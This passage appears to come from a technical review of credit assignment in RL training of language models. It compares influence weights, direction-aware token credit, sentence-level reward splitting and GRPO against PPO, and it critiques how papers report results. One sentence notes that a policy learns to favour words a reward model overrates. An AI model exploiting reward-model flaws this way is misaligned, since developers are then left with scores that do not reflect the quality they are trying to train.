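With the controls included, influence weights ranked first and inverted weights last for every model, which is better evidence that the measure is useful than a comparison with equal weights alone. But the gain over equal weights was only about one point, and was statistically significant at the end of training for only one of the three models. Training with influence weights reached the final accuracy of equal weights in less than half as many steps, though each step took 32% to 74% longer. Khandoga and colleagues expected less benefit in programming, where many parts of an answer must be right at the same time.

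In Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment, Hu and colleagues use the gradient of a reward model to predict whether raising or lowering each token's probability would increase the reward. They give larger weights to updates with larger predicted gains. For models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the method got higher average scores than GRPO on all four of their measures of answer quality. The weights average 1 within each answer, but that doesn't keep the average update the same, because the test requires the right mean at each prefix and token.

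Chen and colleagues argue that such fine distinctions can be harmful when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. People judge claims and sentences, and the effect of a single word on a reward model's score may be an accident of training. Their method therefore first divides the reward among sentences, by replacing each sentence with variants and measuring how the reward changes, and then makes limited adjustments within each sentence. The concern is reasonable because, although larger batches can average out random errors in the weights, the policy will learn to use words that the reward model consistently overrates.

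### More answers or finer credit

With fixed resources, developers can either sample more answers and give all tokens in an answer the same coefficient, or sample fewer answers and assign credit within each more precisely. In a survey, Zhang found no systematic comparison of the two options and conjectured that finer credit becomes worthwhile as answers get longer.

The later study by Wei and colleagues partly supports this. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less computation, because it didn't have to train or run a critic.

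This is good evidence that a shared coefficient is enough when developers can generate many samples. It has no bias from a critic's errors, and larger batches reduce its noise. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's success with 512 answers per update also supports this conclusion.

The case for finer credit is strongest for long agent tasks. Generating the attempts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal experiments, not counting the processors that ran the sandboxes. If an attempt takes hours or uses expensive tools, a developer may never reach the batch size at which GRPO catches up. A biased update that points in roughly the right direction is then better than an unbiased one that is mostly noise. But the evidence from long language-model runs is limited because the terminal experiments used one model and one training run per setting.

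Evidence on most other methods is harder to interpret. Zhang examined how 42 papers on credit assignment reported their experiments. Nearly all of them compared their method with a matched baseline and tested the effect of the credit-assignment component separately. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, and only 21 reported how much extra computation was needed to assign credit. Half reported no measure of uncertainty, and only ten repeated the training, including just one of the 15 papers on reasoning. The 42 papers weren't a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. Still, many of the reported gains are only a few points, and a single training run can't show whether a gain of that size would recur.
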